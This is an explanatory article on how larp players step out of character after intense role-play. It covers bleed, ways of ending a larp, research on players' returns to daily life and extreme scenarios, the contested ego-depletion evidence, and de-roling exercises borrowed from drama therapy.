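# De-roling, Debriefing and Post-Larp Blues after Intense Role-Play

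## Larp and the end of play

In a larp, or live-action role-playing game, players physically act as characters in a shared fiction for hours or days. When it ends, they stop being those characters, often within minutes, and go home. Larp communities have developed several practices for this transition. De-roling is a deliberate procedure for stepping out of character. A debrief is a structured conversation after play about what participants experienced. Aftercare is the support that players and organisers give one another over the following hours, days and weeks. Some players feel low or empty afterwards and call this post-larp blues or post-larp depression, neither of which is a clinical diagnosis.

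The thirty larps that Stenros and Montola (2010) documented in *Nordic Larp* had between six and a thousand players and lasted from an afternoon to a week. Larp settings range from fantasy wars to family dramas. In *Live-Action Role-Playing Games*, Harviainen, Bienia and colleagues give three conditions for larp: participants play a character and not merely a social role; they share a fictional reality, and breaking it counts as a breach of play; and at least some of them are physically present as their characters.

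### Five days on Herdla

The larp *1942 – Noen å stole på?* ("Someone to trust?") took place in October 2000 on Herdla, a barren island off Norway's west coast. For five days, 130 people lived as if it were October 1942 and German forces occupied the country. Seventy or eighty of them played villagers, spread over five or six houses, and a German garrison was about a kilometre away. To prepare, players made their own costumes, attended several meetings and workshops, and read 200 to 300 pages on life during the war.

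The players of *1942* then lived as their characters. Fishermen put to sea whatever the weather, seamstresses worked in a textile workshop, and housewives exchanged ration stamps and gossip at the grocery store, where the goods on sale were antiques or detailed reproductions. Players were to do and say everything in character, including at night. When the air alarm went off at midnight, they had to be in character from the moment they woke. Eirik Fatland, who played an old Jewish refugee and wrote the chapter on *1942* in Stenros and Montola's book, recalls that most of the time nothing in particular happened.

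Not every larp keeps its players in character overnight. In *Playing First Contact in Eclipse, a Spectacular 3-day Sci-Fi Larp* (2025), Adrian Hon describes a 150-player event on a fictional space base near Kraków, where most players took a coach to a hotel each night and slept as themselves.

Much of larp descends from tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players describe what their characters do. In a larp, players physically act as their characters, walking and speaking for them. Rules provide substitutes for anything dangerous or impossible, so players may settle a fight with foam swords or rock-paper-scissors.

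Stage acting is closer to larp. In *Immersion into LARP*, Bowman compares larp to improvised theatre without an outside audience, where the players both enact the story and watch it. Fatland still thinks theatre is a poor metaphor for *1942*, because theatre selects and abstracts, while his days on Herdla consisted of unedited cooking, patrolling and talk. The endings also differ. An actor knows the last line from rehearsals and has usually been in the role for an evening, whereas the players on Herdla had no scripted last line and had been in their roles for most of a week.

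### Character, alibi and bleed

A character is the fictional person a player embodies, with its own history and relationships. In *Eclipse*, Hon played Bex, a nomad who distrusts relationships. The character came with nine pages of text: three of personal history, three of diary, and the rest on ties to other characters. Harviainen and colleagues write that everyone in a larp is present both as a character and as a player, and that the two rarely have the same goals.

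Larp players can do things in play that they would never do at home because they have an alibi, the shared understanding that a character's acts are not the player's own. Stark, in *Performing the Real*, gives the example of a larp that needs a serial killer. The other players might be suspicious of someone who asked for the part, but if the facilitator assigns the roles or the players draw them from a hat, whoever gets the killer has an excuse to play him well. Hugaas, in *Bleed and Identity*, describes alibi as a social contract that players often make without noticing, and adds that it doesn't entitle anyone to behave however they wish.

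Alibi determines who is responsible for an act, but it doesn't change how the act felt to the person who did it or the person it was done to. Larpers use the word "bleed" for the passage of feelings, thoughts or habits between player and character. The game designer Emily Care Boss introduced the term at a Finnish convention in 2007.

Bleed-in occurs when a player's own feelings carry over into the character. On the last day of *Eclipse*, Hon's team took a group photograph without him, and he was a little annoyed. He was also worried that his character Bex, who was supposed to be a loner, was getting on too well with everyone. So he turned the annoyance up from what he reckoned was a 3 to a 10, swore at his teammates in character and announced that he would ask for a transfer. At the party afterwards, one of them asked whether he had really been annoyed, which was a reasonable question because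 some of Bex's irritation had started as Hon's own.

In bleed-out, the character's experiences affect the player. In an essay for the game publisher By Night Studios, Bowman gives the example of someone who feels more confident in ordinary life after playing an influential figure in a vampire larp. She treats bleed as neutral in itself and as part of why people larp, since a larp that didn't affect players emotionally would bore them.

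It is hard to say how common bleed is, because the only evidence is what players report, and some report none. Hugaas thinks it unlikely that anyone is exempt. He proposes a "bleed perception threshold", an intensity below which bleed occurs but the player doesn't notice it, much as a sound can be too faint to hear. A microphone can detect such a sound, but no existing method can distinguish bleed below the threshold from no bleed at all.

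### The three phases

Role-playing scholars often describe the course of a larp using an anthropological model of rites of passage, the ceremonies that move people from one social position to another. Arnold van Gennep studied these rites, and Victor Turner later developed an account of their middle stage. Bowman's *Returning to the Real World* (2014) uses a version of this model with three phases. During preparation, participants ready themselves physically and emotionally. In the liminal phase (from the Latin for "threshold"), different social rules replace the usual ones and participants take on new roles. In the return, they leave those roles and go back to ordinary life, keeping the memories.

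*Eclipse* fits the scheme closely. Preparation began weeks ahead, when players listed the characters they would be happy to play and the organisers asked them to record a short video, in character, about their hopes for the mission. On the first day, players attended three one-hour workshops, which are sessions before a larp where participants learn the rules, build ties between their characters and agree on limits. They learned to say "I'm done here" to leave a scene without explaining themselves, and to start a staged fight by verbal invitation from everyone involved. They were also given an explicit alibi before play: a character might hold colonialist views, but these were not the player's. Play itself was the liminal phase. The return began with a party and continued the next morning with a two-hour session of de-roling and discussion, which Hon missed because he had left for the airport.

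In her essay for By Night Studios, Bowman argues that rituals succeed best when all three phases have clear boundaries. She draws on ritual theory and long experience as an organiser, but does not compare larps that mark the phases with larps that do not. Her best example is the campaign larp, in which players return to the same characters session after session. Between sessions they plot their next moves and write to one another in character, so preparation, play and return overlap. She believes this is associated with more of the unpleasant kind of bleed, and that the risk grows the longer someone plays one character.

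The analogy with ritual also has limits when participants return to everyday life. After an initiation ceremony or a wedding, people return to a community that knows about the rite and treats them differently because of it, whereas larpers return to family and colleagues who weren't there. The other participants, who do know what happened, have also gone home, and after a large international larp they may live in several countries.

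### How organisers end a larp

In her essay on endings, *To Live Happily Ever After* (in *Role, Play, Art*, edited by Fritzon and Wrigstad, 2006), Ada Fredelius observed that Swedish organisers had learned to begin a larp gradually, using the first stretch of play to let people sink into their characters. They gave the ending much less thought because they assumed the game was over by then. Fredelius objected that the ending sets the players' mood for everything that follows, including de-roling, and she described three techniques.

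Fredelius named the bluntest ending Sudden Death. At an agreed time, an organiser announces that the larp is over, and people chat, take pictures and pack. She found it most often in Norwegian and Swedish fantasy larps, usually with no de-roling afterwards. It clears the site quickly and may do no harm where nobody was very deeply involved. But it breaks the players' concentration along with the fiction, so an organiser who wants them to stay for a joint activity has already lost their attention. Players out of earshot may not learn that the game has ended.

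With Choose the Red Pill, each player ends the larp individually by performing an action that becomes possible only late in the game and that everyone must eventually perform. In *Moira*, an urban fantasy larp, fairies held a trial over the future of humankind while two of their leaders lay in state. One by one, the players said farewell to the dead, cast a vote and left the game by walking out of the room. At *Mellan himmel och hav* ("Between heaven and sea"), players went to bed in character and woke up as themselves. Everyone can finish at their own pace, and Fredelius thought this a good start to de-roling. The drawback is a "twilight zone" in which players who are about to stop cannot tell whether the others are still in character, and some players will prolong the larp to get every last minute of it. She therefore advised organisers to have players leave the physical space as well.

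Time To Go is a mass scene for which players get instructions beforehand. The organisers of *Vreden* ("The Rage"), a larp about a Red Army platoon in the Second World War, led the soldiers outside, marched them into artificial mist and had them shot. The group finishes together in one mood, with no doubt about who is still playing, and can go straight to de-roling. However, the scene may interrupt whatever a player was doing.

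Fredelius also suggested closing a larp the way it opened, such as with the same music or a similar monologue. All her advice is craft knowledge, supported by remarks from one participant and one organiser, and she did not measure how players fared with each technique. Her categories have lasted well, though. Nineteen years later, *Eclipse* ended with a clear example of her Time To Go category. The players gathered in a vast dome to merge with an alien species, and then a hidden projector showed the videos they had recorded before the larp. Hon could not imagine a better transition back to reality.

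Even a well-made ending is abrupt for someone who has been in character for days. Their clothes, work, surroundings and the way other people address them have all supported the character, and these supports disappear more or less at once. The alibi ends too, so an insult after the last scene can no longer be attributed to the character. Good dramatic design can make the break sharper by putting the strongest scenes last. Hon had felt somewhat distant from Bex for thirty hours. *Eclipse* seemed "astonishingly real" to him only on the final evening, when the team made its peace in an empty auditorium, and a few hours later he was on the coach to his hotel.

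### Where the return can go wrong

Trouble can arise over the role, the feelings, the company a player keeps and the daily routine.

A role may persist after a larp as a habit or a conviction. In *Europa*, Nordic players spent four days as refugees in a reception centre. Writing afterwards in Fritzon and Wrigstad's collection, Tova Gerge and Gabriel Widing described an anxiety that rose in the stomach when someone hoisted a national flag. It is debatable whether this counts as a failure to leave the role, since the larp was designed to produce an aversion to nationalism.

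Feelings can also outlast the fiction, and they can differ between players. At the debrief after *1942*, some players burst into the national anthem. Others were angry at the singing, and Fatland felt what he calls a deep and dizzying pain. A woman he calls Hilde Skånlia had had an uneventful larp. She had noticed graffiti on the grocery store that called someone a Nazi and the child of a Nazi, and had admired it as part of the set. Later that month she learned that it was real. Somebody had painted it a year before the larp to attack the son of a local man on whom one of the characters was based. She sat in her flat in Oslo and cried. Fatland attributes the pain more to such connections between the larp and the world the players returned to than to events in play.

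Relationships are harder to restore after a larp because they involve people who never played. *Mellan himmel och hav* trained its participants to touch and desire without regard to gender or looks, and Gerge and Widing report many break-ups and love affairs afterwards. The former players thought of themselves as an ensemble and sometimes treated outsiders as a threat, and the consequences were still obvious three years later. That larp was an extreme case, designed to unsettle norms about touch and desire. Monash Lens' *‘Reality bleed’, and the blurred lines of live-action role-playing* (2022) relays anecdotes about larpers who fall in love with other characters and marriages that break up, but gives no numbers.

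Davide Orazi, who studied how larpers return to ordinary life, says in Monash University's *When worlds collide* that players bring back a trace of the experience, which may clash with everyday life. Bowman writes that ordinary life can feel alienating after the intensity of a game. The disruption can also be welcome. Before the larp *Eclipse*, Hon had solved online puzzles for about 45 minutes a day, 556 days in a row, and had come to see it as an addiction. He stopped during the larp because he had something better to do. A month later, his work, exercise and reading were mostly as before, but he had not gone back to the puzzles.

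## What players carry home from a character

Hon came home from *Eclipse* without his puzzle habit. Others come home with new things, such as a gesture, a rule of conduct or a longing for a place that existed for one weekend. Davide Orazi spent four years collecting such accounts for *There and Back Again* (Journal of Consumer Research, 2023), a study with Tom van Laer, a narratologist at the University of Sydney.

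Orazi did all the fieldwork, between the middle of 2015 and the middle of 2019, and played in all four events himself.

| Larp | Fiction | Players | Hours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dracarys* (Italy, 2016) | The world of *Game of Thrones* | 330 | 48 | 11 |
| *Conscience* (Spain, 2018) | A theme park staffed by robots, after *Westworld* | 85 | 60 | 6 |
| *Demetra* (Italy, 2019) | A dystopia with reversed gender roles | 78 | 42 | 5 |
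| *Dracarys* (Italy, 2019) | A rerun of the 2016 larp | 204 | 48 | 7 |

Orazi observed for 198 hours, the combined length of the four larps. The 29 interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour and a half. Seven players of *Conscience* also kept a diary for the week after it ended, writing freely under the headings "Day 1", "Day 2" and so on. Orazi joined the players' Facebook groups for three of the events and saved nearly 3,000 pages of screenshots. To find out what lasted, he and van Laer went back to eight of the interviewees, four of them four years after the first *Dracarys* and four two years after *Conscience*.

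### A lost world and a lost role

Orazi and van Laer borrow two terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A frame is the shared understanding of what kind of situation people are in and how they should behave. A role is the behavior expected of a particular person within that frame. A larp layers an invented frame and role over the everyday ones, and players lose both when play stops. Orazi and van Laer argue that each loss produces its own kind of bleed.

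They call the first kind disembedding, meaning separation from the fictional world and its norms. Some of it is homesickness. One player, just back from *Dracarys*, wrote on Facebook that something was missing, and listed the starry sky, the rags and the ruins. Norms can also persist as habits. In *Demetra*, women opened doors for men, who were supposed to be weak. Afterwards Arion (all the names are pseudonyms), a 37-year-old IT manager, reached a door at the same moment as a woman, and each waited for the other to open it. Arya, who had eaten with her hands from a bowl throughout *Dracarys*, almost had trouble using a fork afterwards.

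Dolores had played a park guest in the larp *Conscience*, where a stranger who approached you was usually offering a piece of plot. Some time later, she met a work acquaintance in a hotel lobby, made small talk easily and flirted a little with his friend. On the way to the lift, she caught herself thinking that she had set things up well for tomorrow's play.

The second kind, dissociation, is difficulty letting go of the role. (Psychiatrists use the word differently, for disruptions of memory, awareness or identity.) Bernard's character, Isaac Rothschild, wore four gold rings. After the larp, Bernard tried to give them up but kept touching the places where they had been. He wrote on Facebook that he had started with three rings and was down to two, and asked whether there was a rehab clinic for ring addiction. He then corrected himself, saying that the rings he needed were Isaac's. Ygritte,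 a 47-year-old clerk, had no such trouble. Her fighter in *Dracarys* had so little inner life that when the character died, she said goodbye and thought no more about it. She thinks returning is harder when a character is complex and touches on something that has hurt the player before.

Both kinds involve the body. The day after *Conscience*, Orazi was sitting outside a bar in Málaga with other players when they heard a bang. Their right hands went to their hips, where they had worn holsters until the previous day. It took them about three seconds to see that the wind had knocked over a pavement sign, and then they laughed. Orazi also had dreams set in the fiction, both during and after the larps.

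An incident can be hard to assign to one kind of bleed. When Arion waited at the door, he was following a rule of *Demetra*'s world, but he was also doing what his character had done for two days. Dolores's case is also ambiguous, because she had learned both how strangers behave in the park and how a confident guest responds. The distinction is probably more useful for asking players what they miss than for classifying their behavior.

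None of the players whom Orazi and van Laer quote seriously mistook themselves for their characters. Brienne's wording came closest. After *Dracarys*, she wrote that she had lived with another mind and heart, and asked in capital letters for someone to bring her back to reality, but in the same post she called the character a mask. Players describe a milder confusion about which traits are their own. Missandei, who does not think of herself as impulsive, played an impulsive character, then began to act impulsively in ordinary life and found that it helped her. Jaime said that an earlier larp, *Inside Hamlet*, had shocked him and made him question who he was. Orazi and van Laer also cite research on online role-playing games that links a strong overlap between player and character to withdrawal symptoms and identity problems after play. That research applies only partly to larp, because an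 online player can log in again the same evening.

### Four courses of return

People who attend the same larp return from it very differently. Orazi and van Laer attribute this to the tension between the fiction and the life a player goes back to. Thoros, a financial consultant who finds his daily work bleak, told them that his bleed overflows when a larp lets him lead others and raise the dead. Elsie, a policy adviser, played one of the writers who devised storylines for the park in *Conscience*, and she could watch through dozens of cameras as other players acted out her plots. Her writing at work had never been like that, and two years later she still missed the feeling. Orazi and van Laer distinguish four ways this return can go.

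In the absent course, players experience little or no bleed because they never became very involved. Despoina, a teacher, disliked the dystopia of *Demetra* and said there was nothing in it she wanted to bring home. Orazi gave Monash University a more cheerful example of people who spend three days drinking in the tavern, hand in their costume and go home after a bit of fun.

Players who follow the compensatory course miss the larp, but their ordinary lives do not clash with it, so they look for the fiction elsewhere. Robert, an actor, rushed to watch the new episodes of *Westworld* after playing *Conscience*, and installed a mobile game based on the series. For these players, it is mainly their relationship with the fiction that changes. One man came home from *Dracarys*, read up on the noble houses of *Game of Thrones* and laughed because other fans did not know what had "really" happened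 at the wedding he had attended.

In the cathartic course, the memory of the larp makes players question some part of their ordinary lives. Rewatching the series is no longer enough and may make them feel worse, which is why several players of *Conscience* were afraid to watch science fiction. Instead, players write, talk and think about what happened until they can connect it with the rest of their lives, a process Orazi and van Laer call retrospective integration.

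Ashley, a 44-year-old IT manager, recorded this process in his diary. In a scene of *Conscience* he had to watch the gang rape of his character's sister, which brought back memories of the rape of a close friend when he was at university in the early 1990s. In the first days at home he craved company and wanted to tell his stories. On the second day he could not settle to work and told his boss not to expect much from him. On the third day the feeling was just as strong, and in the evening he struggled not to lose his temper with his daughter. On the fourth and fifth days he wanted both to see people and to hide, and he began to be able to think about the scene. He did not blame the organisers or anyone else. In Monash Lens, Orazi gives a gentler example of the same process. Jared, a full-time administrator, played a huntsman for three days and discovered that he loved manual work outdoors.

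The delayed course begins with bleed so strong that the player avoids everything connected with the larp. Theresa, a web developer, was in an abusive relationship when she played *Conscience*, and her character had similar problems. In one scene she put a lantern on a table and turned it up all the way to show how she felt in the larp compared with the dimness of her daily life. Going back to that life was painful, and for a long time she kept her distance from the whole experience. About a year later she left the relationship, and she believes the larp set this in motion. Orazi and van Laer found few cases like hers.

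The same player can react differently to different larps. Jaime, whom *Inside Hamlet* had shocked, played a light-hearted mercenary in the first *Dracarys* and felt hardly any bleed afterwards. He attributed this to the event's tone, which suggests that bleed depends on a larp's design as well as on the life a player returns to.

### What the interviews can show

A clash with ordinary life could plausibly make the return harder, but the study cannot establish this because Orazi and van Laer learned about each player's dissatisfaction from the same interviews and posts in which that player described the bleed. Someone who is miserable after a larp may well judge their job more harshly that week. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would have to ask players about their work and relationships before the event and then see whose return was hardest. Orazi surveyed 32 people before the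 first *Dracarys*, mostly about their expectations, but he later interviewed none of them.

Theresa's story raises a similar difficulty. Two years after playing the larp, when she had already left her partner, she told Orazi what it had done for her. Her testimony doesn't show whether the larp led her to leave or whether she was already close to leaving when she signed up and found the lantern a good way to describe it.

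We also can't tell from the interviews how common any of this is. The four larps had 697 places in total, and Orazi and van Laer chose their interviewees for what they could contribute to the theory. They do not report how many people followed each course. Twenty-one of the 29 interviews were with women, which they attribute to the subject matter, since two of the larps dealt with abuse or patriarchy and women may have been readier to talk about those. Players who had a pleasant weekend and forgot about it also had less reason to agree to an interview. Difficult returns are therefore probably more common in the sample than after an average larp.

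Orazi's own participation helped the research in some ways and hurt it in others. An outsider would not have reached for a gun in Málaga, and might not have been there when a woman who had played an assertive security expert burst into tears at the end of *Demetra*. She told Orazi that she was sorry not to be a more confident role model for her daughter. But Orazi and the other larpers all already knew the word "bleed", and Arion said that many players go looking for it. People who expect bleed, and rather want it, may use the word for tiredness or ordinary reluctance to go back to work. The Facebook posts need particular care because the players were writing for one another, often as a joke. Bernard's request for a rehab clinic is evidence that he missed the rings, but very weak evidence of withdrawal.

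The study does establish that such returns occur, and it describes them in some detail. Its diaries are the best evidence of this, because Ashley wrote about his third day that same day, before he knew how the week would end.

### After extreme scenarios

The players in Orazi's study had been in character for two days or more, in costume and in elaborate settings, but shorter, simpler games can also have an aftermath. For *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing*, Montola (2010) interviewed 15 people about two scenarios that last two or three hours and take place in a single room, without costumes. Both belong to Nordic freeform, a mixture of larp, tabletop role-playing and improvised theatre.

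Ten of the 15 had played *Gang Rape*, in which the players act out the events before and after a rape. They narrate the rape without touching, but those playing the rapists must look the victim's player in the eye and may not pause or repeat themselves. The other five had played *The Journey*, about four survivors of a catastrophe who end up killing and eating one of the group. Montola wanted to know why anyone would do this for recreation. Almost all his interviewees valued the experience even though it had made them feel terrible, and they had chosen it partly because it would.

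Some effects outlasted the game. One participant who played a rapist began to shake towards the end of the scene and could not stop during lunch. Most of the interviewees felt unusually close to at least some of their fellow players, even if they had learned nothing new about them. Others felt guilty. Montola distinguishes direct bleed, in which the player feels roughly what the character feels, from indirect bleed, in which the player feels something that the character would not. A player's guilt about the acts of a remorseless character is indirect bleed. Such guilt can make the aftermath lonely. One of the rapists' players noticed that most of the attention afterwards went to the victim's player, and felt too guilty to ask for any.

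A few players of both scenarios still had bad feelings towards an antagonist's player days later. The worst account comes from someone who played a character called The Man in *The Journey*. This player cried a good deal during the game, took short breaks to ease their breathing, and thought about leaving but stayed, possibly out of respect for the others. Long after the game, they told Montola that they hated *The Journey* and were still somewhat afraid of the person who had played their tormentor. Their group had not held a debrief, for practical reasons, and they regretted this. One of the *Gang Rape* groups held a debrief immediately after play and another ten hours later, and one member was sure they would have coped less well without them. The debriefs may not explain why these two players coped differently, because the player of The Man was already in distress during the game. Players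 of *Gang Rape* must also read the whole booklet before taking part, whereas players of *The Journey* find out what it contains as they play.

Montola says his sample is too small to judge whether these games are psychologically safe. The people missing from it matter as much as its size. One player walked out of *The Journey* early on, and Montola did not interview them. Another person declined to discuss a similar game, about the bullying of a fat man, because it had gone badly for them. His interviewees were also veterans, often with ten or twenty years of role-playing experience, so their composure is weak evidence of how a beginner would fare.

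Both studies may also have changed the experiences they were recording. Several of Montola's interviewees were glad to go over the game again, and one said the conversation helped her work out why it had been a good experience. Orazi and van Laer write that Ashley's diary helped him cope. Players outside such studies may have a harder time, or they may brood less.

### Does self-control run out?

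*Bleed-out on the Brain* (Leonard and Thurman, 2018) proposes an explanation, drawn from psychology and neuroscience, for why someone might stay afraid of a person who had only been playing a part. The paper is theoretical, based on laboratory findings rather than data from players.

Leonard and Thurman start from the idea that the body responds to events in play much as it would to real ones. Working together under stress probably releases oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust. Rejection increases activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region also involved in the distress of physical pain. Neither response depends on whether the ally or the bully is fictional. The player then has to interpret what they feel, and people can mistake the source of their excitement. In a 1974 experiment, men who met a female experimenter on a rickety bridge were more likely to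 phone her later than men who met her on a safe one, presumably because they mistook some of their fear for attraction. A larper can make the same mistake and direct at another player the fondness or dislike they feel for that player's character.

The remedy would be for players to keep reminding themselves that the feeling comes from the story. Leonard and Thurman argue that this takes self-control, and that self-control is a limited resource. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed this theory, known as ego depletion, in 1998. In Leonard and Thurman's view, larps use up self-control in many ways, because players make choices, manage emotions, suppress thoughts, present themselves in a certain way and go without food. Players would then be worst at separating character from self after they have played the longest.

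Organisers could therefore stock the out-of-character rest area with snacks and sugary drinks, or offer jokes, small gifts and meditation. Players could decide in advance how they will respond to a difficult scene, since an "if this happens, I will do that" plan is supposed to take less self-control than improvising. They could also give in to some of the character's emotions to save their strength for others. Leonard and Thurman warn against leaving the fiction too often, arguing that switching in and out also uses up self-control.

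Most of this advice depends on ego depletion being real, and the evidence for that has weakened a lot. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. Researchers express the difference as *d*, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A 2010 summary of the published experiments found a *d* of 0.62, a respectable effect in psychology. Martin Hagger, who worked on that summary, recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his laboratory had trouble reproducing the effect before he began the summary.

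*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) reported tests of 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, following a plan fixed beforehand. The effect size fell to *d* = 0.04, which is close to zero. Leonard and Thurman's paper, published two years later, does not discuss this result.

Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks in the 2016 replication were not typical, so Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked specialists to propose better ones for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Vohs and Schmeichel were not hostile to the theory, and had written some of the studies on which Leonard and Thurman rely. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, and each laboratory chose one of two procedures. In one, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page, and then half of them did it again under a complicated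 rule about neighbouring vowels. The experimenters then timed how long everyone persisted with line-drawing puzzles, most of which were impossible. In the other procedure, participants wrote about a recent trip, half of them without using any word that contained an "a" or an "n". They then answered questions that required a reasoned guess, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

Participants given the harder versions rated them as far more effortful and frustrating, and somewhat more tiring. Yet they did almost as well on the second task as everyone else (*d* = 0.06). This result was compatible with no effect. The data were about four times as likely if there was no depletion effect as if the effect had the moderate size the team had assumed in advance.

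The matter may not be settled. Vohs and colleagues had to exclude about 30 per cent of their participants under the rules they had set. With those participants included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the test could not settle the question in either direction. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) reports that other preregistered experiments have found effects, though smaller than expected, while recent reviews that correct for unpublished failures put the average close to zero. It also notes that reviews have cast doubt on the role of blood sugar, which was the reason for the snacks.

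Some defenders of ego depletion have also changed the theory. According to *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay in its favour, a tired person still has some willpower but is saving it, and can make a full effort if the reward is good enough. Under the older theory, a player at the end of a long larp weekend cannot keep character and self apart, but under the newer one they could if it mattered enough to them.

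None of these experiments resembles a larp. The demanding task lasted between five and fifteen minutes, and the participants were 21 years old on average and presumably rested. Players after three days in a desert may be cold, hungry and short of sleep, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on how they handle their feelings. Vohs and colleagues found signs of a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but this was an exploratory analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Exhaustion may well make bleed worse, but the depletion experiments don't provide good grounds for thinking so. Nobody has yet measured players' self-control during a larp and compared it with how they felt about one another afterwards.

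The first half of Leonard and Thurman's explanation does not depend on a limited resource. A player can attach fear to the wrong person whether or not they are depleted, and the player of The Man seems to have done so after only three hours. Leonard and Thurman also recommend telling players beforehand what a larp contains. This makes sense whether or not the theory holds, because people cannot consent to something they don't know about.

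## De-roling: stepping out of the character

Therapists who use drama have practised de-roling for longer than larpers. They need it because a member of a therapy group may have to play another member's violent father and then sit beside that member.

### From psychodrama to larp

The psychiatrist Jacob L. Moreno invented psychodrama, a group therapy in which people act out their difficulties as well as talk about them. One member, the protagonist, works on something from his or her own life and chooses other members to play the people involved, while a therapist directs. For example, a man who cannot bring himself to ask for a raise might first re-enact his last meeting with his boss. He then plays a scene in which he confronts his father, whom the boss reminds him of, and finally returns to the boss's office to practise asking.

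De-roling comes right after the closing scene. The member who played the father wipes his hands down his arms, as if brushing something off, and tells the protagonist that he is no longer the father but Scott, a member of the group. If he wore a scarf to mark the role, he takes it off. This takes a few seconds. The group then clears away the props and returns to the circle for sharing, in which members say how the scene connects with their own lives.

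The sharing only works if people speak as themselves. In the early days, audience members commented on the protagonist's performance instead. Zerka Moreno, Jacob's wife and collaborator, described a session after which several psychiatrists analysed the protagonist, a young woman, and left her hurt and confused. Moreno asked them about their own daughters, and from then on the sharing excluded interpretation and advice. Scott would find it hard to speak about his own life while he or the protagonist still partly thought of him as the father. He may also need to step out of the role for his own sake, because protagonists often turn out to have picked someone with a similar unresolved problem.

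Drama therapy is a looser relative of psychodrama that draws on the whole range of theatrical activity. *De-Roling from Experiences and Identities in Virtual Worlds* (Gualeni, Vella and Harrington, 2017) lists taking off masks and costumes and leaving the space where the scene took place among drama therapy's de-roling exercises. A group tends to repeat the same exercises at every meeting, so they become a ritual.

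The exercises clearly resemble larp practice, but it is harder to say how they reached larp. *Returning to the Real World* traces the formal larp debrief to theatre, educational games and military exercises, and does not mention therapy. Fredelius was already discussing de-roling in Sweden in 2006. Gualeni and colleagues quote a 2013 guide by Stark that recommends a small farewell ritual for the character without using the term "de-roling", and a 2016 chapter by Bowman and Evan Torner that uses the term. Larpers probably took some exercises from therapists and arrived at others independently, since every player has to take off their costume anyway.

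Larpers also de-role under different conditions. Scott plays the father for part of one session, with a therapist in the room, and may see the same group again the following week. A larper may have been in character for three days, and the person running the de-roling is often a tired organiser who has to leave soon.

### Five purposes

Savannagh Lassken reviewed what drama therapists had written about de-roling in *Persona non grata*, published in Drama Therapy Review (2017). She found five purposes.

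De-roling can serve five purposes. It can move people away from the enactment, so that everyone knows it has ended. It can let them share and reflect on the enactment, which in larp happens mostly in the debrief. It can help someone let go of a character or of an unpleasant sensation that the character left behind. It can set a boundary that distances the person from the role. Finally, it can help people integrate the character, by learning from it and taking on some of its qualities.

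Therapists intended de-roling to serve these purposes, but the list is not evidence that it achieves any of them. An exercise that serves one purpose may do little for another. For example, handing back a sword clearly marks the end of play but doesn't teach a player why they enjoyed using it.

Letting go of a character and integrating it also seem to conflict, but a concept from drama therapy, which Robert Landy calls aesthetic distance, partly reconciles them. *In the Wings* (Arias, 2019), a thesis on actors and mental health, describes it as a state in which people can feel an emotion and still think about what is happening. Someone too close to the role is overwhelmed by it, while someone too far away feels nothing and learns nothing. On this view, stepping back from a character helps a player decide what to do with it. Lassken's definition, quoted in *Parting with the Part* (Ihidero,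 2020), treats de-roling as a period of transition or incubation that may lead to insight, which is much longer than the few seconds Scott needed.

### What players do

Lassken sorted the techniques into four groups, according to whether they use mental images, bodily sensation, speech or physical action. A client might picture a rubbish bin and throw the role's leftover feelings into it, or say goodbye to the room. The larp procedures draw mainly on the last three groups.

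Players can begin by shaking out their arms and legs, or by sweeping their hands down their bodies as if brushing the character off. After three days as a soldier or a duchess, players have picked up the character's way of standing and walking, and the movement is supposed to break that habit.

Then each player takes off a piece of costume, or picks up another of the character's objects, and puts it in the centre of the circle. The other players recognised the character by the costume, so removing it should change how they see the player as well as how the player feels. It also gives the character a definite end in front of the group. The effect has limits, since Bernard still missed his character's gold rings after he had begun to take them off.

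Saying one's own name is a drama-therapy technique that transfers easily to larp. Players say who they are and name a few ways they differ from their characters. This is meant to re-establish the everyday identity that others stopped addressing when play began. It helps if the group uses the player's own name in reply.

Next, each player names one quality of the character that they like and want to keep, and one that they dislike and want to leave behind. This requires the player to examine the character instead of just setting it aside. The exercise assumes that a role has separable parts and that a player can choose among them.

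From this point on, players refer to their characters in the third person. In the examples from *Returning to the Real World*, a player who says "you yelled at me" accuses another player, whereas one who says that her character felt scared when his character screamed at her describes an event in a story. The second wording attributes both the screaming and the fear to the characters. Bowman expects this to put some distance between players and their roles and to calm hostility between people whose characters were enemies. She bases this recommendation on her experience with larp communities.

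### Ten minutes for a tyrant

De-roling has no standard script, but the exercises combine easily. In a hypothetical example, Karin has spent three days playing a duke who seized his neighbours' land and had a servant flogged in front of the household. She is now standing with five other players in the hall where the Duke held court.

For the first two minutes, the players shake out their limbs while a facilitator slowly counts down from ten a few times. Karin has held her chin up and her shoulders back since Friday, and now she lets them drop. Over the next two minutes, the players take turns putting an object on the floor. Karin takes off the Duke's chain of office, lays it down and steps back.

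Giving names takes about a minute. Karin gives hers and adds that she teaches chemistry and that she apologises to people who bump into her. The others greet her as Karin.

That leaves three minutes for the qualities, or half a minute each. Karin would like to keep the Duke's habit of finishing his sentence when someone interrupts, and to leave behind his pleasure in watching people try to guess whether he was angry.

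In the last two minutes, players speak briefly to someone whose character had a difficult relationship with theirs. Karin tells Jonas, who played the servant, that the Duke ordered the flogging because he was afraid of looking weak. Jonas says that his character never forgave him. Then Karin asks Jonas how he is, using "you" because she is now addressing the player. All six leave the objects where they are and go to another room for the debrief.

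The circle gives Karin the same turn as everyone else, which matters because a villain's player may feel too guilty to ask for attention, as one of Montola's interviewees did. But the exercise cannot settle a real grievance. If Jonas had used the agreed signal to stop the flogging and Karin had ignored it, his complaint would be about Karin, and talking about the Duke would help her avoid it. Bowman herself notes that larpers sometimes use third-person remarks like "it's what my character would have done" to dismiss a person in distress. A facilitator therefore has to listen for complaints about what a player did and take those complaints out of the exercise.

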